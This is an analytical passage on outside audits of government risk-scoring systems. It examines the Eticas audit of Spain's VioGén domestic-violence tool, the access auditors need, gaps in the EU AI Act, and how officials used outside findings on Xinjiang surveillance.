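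One of those findings is that VioGén "systematically" gave lower scores to murdered women without children. Of the 100 victims known to have children, 48 had a protection order, compared with six of the 21 known to have none. If children made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven. Eticas mentions the small sample in a footnote but not in its list of findings. It found hardly any difference between Spanish and foreign victims.

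It is also unclear which version Eticas tested. The police introduced a new form in March 2019, with a separate scale for the risk of homicide. Nearly all of the 126 killings must have happened before then, so they provide almost no evidence about the new scale, which Eticas said it was assessing.

A later *New York Times* investigation used VioGén's actual scores. According to a copy in the AI Incident Database, a judicial review covered 98 women killed after VioGén had assessed them, and VioGén had rated 55 of them (56 percent) at negligible or low risk. Eticas had calculated the same share from protection orders. This match makes Eticas's overall figure more credible, though the two groups of women probably overlap.

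The ratings may still have had some value. About 83 percent of active cases were rated negligible or low, so if VioGén had assigned ratings at random, about 83 percent of the women killed should have had one of those ratings, rather than 56 percent. The comparison is rough, because the killings span many years and the 83 percent figure comes from a single date. It also understates VioGén's accuracy if police protection saved some of the women with higher ratings. But it shows that an auditor can't judge a risk score from the deaths alone.

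Eticas did not pursue the question of how often the homicide scale's flags would be right in practice, but published figures also allow an estimate. The developers reported that the scale flagged 84 percent of the women who were killed and 40 percent of those who were not, and that 19 percent of flagged women were killed. These figures imply that about one woman in ten in their sample had been killed. In the first half of 2021, police received 70,723 reports of partner violence, and 21 women were killed. If the scale performed as it had in the study, it would have flagged about 28,000 of these cases, at most 18 of which ended in a killing, or one in 1,600. The 19 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to what a flag means in practice. A false alarm does less harm here than on a list of suspects, because it may bring a woman extra help, but police can't closely guard 28,000 women.

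Eticas also claimed that VioGén gives only as many "extreme" ratings as the police can afford. The evidence is that the developers set the thresholds partly to match the available resources. That is a legitimate concern, but a budget cut doesn't change anyone's rating unless someone moves the thresholds. The number of women rated at medium risk or above also rose from about 3,000 in 2015 to almost 9,000 in 2021.

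### How Spanish officials replied

In *Victims denounce failures in VioGén, the algorithm against gender violence* (elDiario.es, 2022), the ministry said the audit lacked academic rigour because it relied on 31 interviews, while VioGén had made more than five million assessments. The number of assessments is irrelevant, because a random sample of 31 women would estimate the share with complaints to within about 15 percentage points whether VioGén had assessed five thousand women or five million. The real problem is that Eticas found the women through a survivors' network, so the sample wasn't random. Eticas itself says the results cannot be generalized.

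López-Ossorio made a better objection when he asked the BBC, "If you don't have access to the data, how can you interpret it?" This is a fair criticism of the homicide analysis, but the ministry itself had refused access to the data. He also feared that an outside audit could endanger the women on file.

In November 2022 Eticas formally requested the technical specification, anonymized data, any audits and the impact assessment. *Resolución reclamación art. 24 LTAIBG* (2023), a ruling by Spain's transparency council (Consejo de Transparencia y Buen Gobierno), records the ministry's answers. The ministry said that anonymized records might still identify people, that no impact assessment existed, and that VioGén was no more AI than the punched cards IBM had used since 1923. It declined to evaluate what it called the "supposed" external audit.

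The council ordered the ministry to hand over the specification within ten working days, which the ministry had already said it could do. The council would not rule on whether the law required the audits and the impact assessment, and said it could not order the release of documents that did not exist. The request still established on the record that a system with hundreds of thousands of cases had no impact assessment.

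In January 2025 the government announced an updated system, VioGén 2, which can no longer rate a woman as facing no risk. That rating, which about 45 percent of active cases had in 2021, was one of Eticas's main complaints. However, The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that officials called the change part of a long-planned update. The change also followed the *Times* investigation, so Eticas's influence cannot be established. The BBC reported later in 2025 that VioGén had still not had an independent audit.

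Eticas has since used the method to audit RisCanvi, a program that estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Desmarais (2024) reported for Euronews that the audit found "substantial deficiencies" in the program's reliability.

### How much access is enough?

An auditor with black-box access can give a system inputs and see its outputs, but can't look inside. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this as the minimum for an informative audit, because it yields direct evidence about the system under review. Eticas lacked even this access, so it couldn't enter two forms that differed in a single answer and see whether that answer changed the score.

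*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than black-box access, which only lets them submit inputs and see outputs. White-box access lets them examine a model's internal workings. With a weighted sum like VioGén's, they could read the weights directly. The numbers inside a large neural network are hard to interpret, but auditors can use them to search for inputs that make the model fail, which they might never find by trying inputs at random. They can also train the model further to see whether it has abilities that ordinary questions don't bring out. Outside-the-box access, as the paper calls it, covers the training data, documentation and results of internal tests.

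The two positions are compatible, since the minimum level of access need not be enough for every purpose. How much access an auditor needs depends on the claim being checked. An auditor with black-box access could check whether VioGén applies its published thresholds, but would need case records to find out how often its ratings are wrong.

Investigators of state systems often can't submit test cases, as a black-box auditor can, but leaks and tenders give them manuals, specifications and internal emails that such an auditor lacks. Casper and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose what access they had, which would also help readers of outside investigations. For example, readers of the VioGén audit need to know that it uses "risk scores" to mean protection orders.

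In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) focus more on the institutions around an audit. They compare AI with fields such as finance and environmental regulation, where outside auditing has a longer history, and argue that outside auditors need legal protection, a way to get access and some assurance that their findings will have an effect. They doubt that audits alone will make operators accountable. The VioGén case supports their view, since Eticas needed a politician's help to get a meeting and the ministry could dismiss its findings without having to test them against the data.

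Legal access would also create problems. López-Ossorio's worry about the women's safety is reasonable, because a leaked file could reveal to a violent man where his former partner lives. But an auditor could work on the ministry's premises and take away only totals, so the risk justifies controlling access but not refusing it. An operator that grants access can also choose a friendly auditor. Eticas complains that most studies of VioGén are by people who helped develop it or have ties to the ministry or the police.

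### Gaps in the EU AI Act

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes police tools that assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, as VioGén does, but the Act covers VioGén only if it is AI. The Act defines AI as a system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, and its preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. VioGén adds up fixed weights, which supports the ministry's view that it is not AI, but its developers derived those weights statistically from thousands of cases, which supports Eticas's view that it is. The same dispute could arise over many police systems, and outside evidence of how developers arrived at a system's rules could help to settle it.

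The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Outsiders can test a government's claim to this exemption by looking for evidence of any other use. If a court file shows that police used the system to investigate burglaries, for example, the claim fails. One authentic document would be enough to raise the issue, though investigators might have no way of getting it.

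Another gap is in the EU's register of high-risk systems. Only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read the entries for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, so the public can't use the register to find out whether a police force has declared a system. Investigators could compile their own list from contracts and information requests, and ask one of those national authorities to compare it with the register. The authority might not tell them the result, but it would know about any system on their list that was missing from the register.

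For most high-risk police systems, the Act also lets the provider assess its own compliance, with no outside check before the system goes into use. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the national authority that supervises the market. That authority can demand documentation and, under certain conditions, source code. Outside investigators can therefore formally submit their findings to a body with better access than they have.

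Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 but have not started, because an amendment that took effect that July postponed them. AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, says the listed high-risk uses will now be covered from 2 December 2027. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) includes law enforcement among the uses affected, and PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, a summary of the provisional deal in May, also names border management. The version of the Act adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems they already used comply. Outside investigation may therefore be one of the few checks on older police systems for several years.

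Since February 2025, the Act has banned predicting that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. To show a breach, an investigator would have to establish what data a system uses and what it leaves out. Tan and colleagues could do something similar for Chicago's risk scores only because the police had released them.

### When officials have relied on outside findings

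The United Nations human rights office began asking China for access to Xinjiang in 2018 and published its assessment four years later. The assessment (OHCHR, 2022) concluded that China had committed serious human rights violations there and that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity. It cited Human Rights Watch's study of the IJOP app, the leaked IJOP bulletins, the Urumqi police database and other leaks.

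The office checked the authenticity of the leaked documents where it could and judged a number of them highly likely to be genuine. It could not authenticate others but found no sign that they were false. It based no finding on a leaked document alone. It also interviewed 40 people, 26 of whom said they had been detained or had worked in facilities in Xinjiang. More than a third of the 40 had never spoken publicly about their experiences, which makes it less likely that the office was hearing the same evidence twice.

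The office's finding that people in the camps had lost their liberty relied heavily on these interviews and on Chinese laws and official statements. It used the Karakax List to illustrate why officials sent people there, and former detainees gave similar reasons, such as foreign travel or having downloaded WhatsApp. The office was more cautious about surveillance, writing that the app, the bulletins and the police database together "suggest" a pattern of invasive monitoring. It did not examine the IJOP itself, so its assessment doesn't confirm that Human Rights Watch described the platform correctly.

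In some respects the office's work was closer to an audit than that of the investigators it cited. It measured China's conduct against treaties China had joined, sent the government a draft for factual comments, and published the reply. But it could only make recommendations. In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against holding a debate on the assessment.

American trade restrictions had more immediate consequences, but their basis is harder to trace. In October 2019 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to 28 Chinese police bodies and companies over abuses in Xinjiang. One was Megvii, although Human Rights Watch had corrected its claim about the company earlier that year. In its published notice, the department said that the 28 were implicated in repression and high-technology surveillance, but it did not give the evidence against each one. It may have had other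 grounds for including Megvii, but outsiders cannot tell whether it relied on the original report, took account of the correction or used neither.

### Detecting, prompting and certifying

Outside investigators could help oversee high-risk AI by detecting systems that operators have not declared, prompting official inquiries, or certifying that a system complies with the rules. Each role requires different evidence.

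Investigators are best at detection, because one authentic file, such as the IJOP app, can be enough to prove that a system exists.

The same methods can expose a private company's unannounced product, as they did when reporters found Flock's AI search tool in files on its login pages. But a company that ran an AI model only on its own servers, for its own staff, might leave no public tender or app to examine. Outsiders would probably have to rely on a leak or a witness.

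To prompt an inquiry, investigators need only enough evidence to justify a question that someone with better access can answer. Posadas was wrong about the arrest records of people on Chicago's list, but the city's inspector general still found serious problems with the scoring program. Eticas's homicide analysis is too weak to show that VioGén underestimates the risk to women without children, but it justifies asking the Interior Ministry to check the claim against its own records, which it could do in an afternoon. If the ministry's only objection is that Eticas lacked those records, it has a poor reason to refuse.

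To certify a high-risk AI system, an auditor has to show that errors are rare across all cases, including those nobody complains about. Suppose the standard allows one wrong flag in 100. An auditor who checks 300 randomly chosen flags and finds no errors can be about 95 percent confident that the system meets it. Three hundred cases from a leak or a victims' group can't support that conclusion, however carefully they are checked, because nobody knows how they differ from the rest. The auditor also has to know that the operator won't change the rule for flagging cases soon after the audit.

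Even the journalists who could run Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model lacked a random sample of people whose true status was known. For police systems, only an auditor with a legal right to the records is likely to get such a sample. Outsiders can still help by telling that auditor where to look. Eticas's interviews, for example, suggest that an audit of VioGén should begin with how officers ask the questions.
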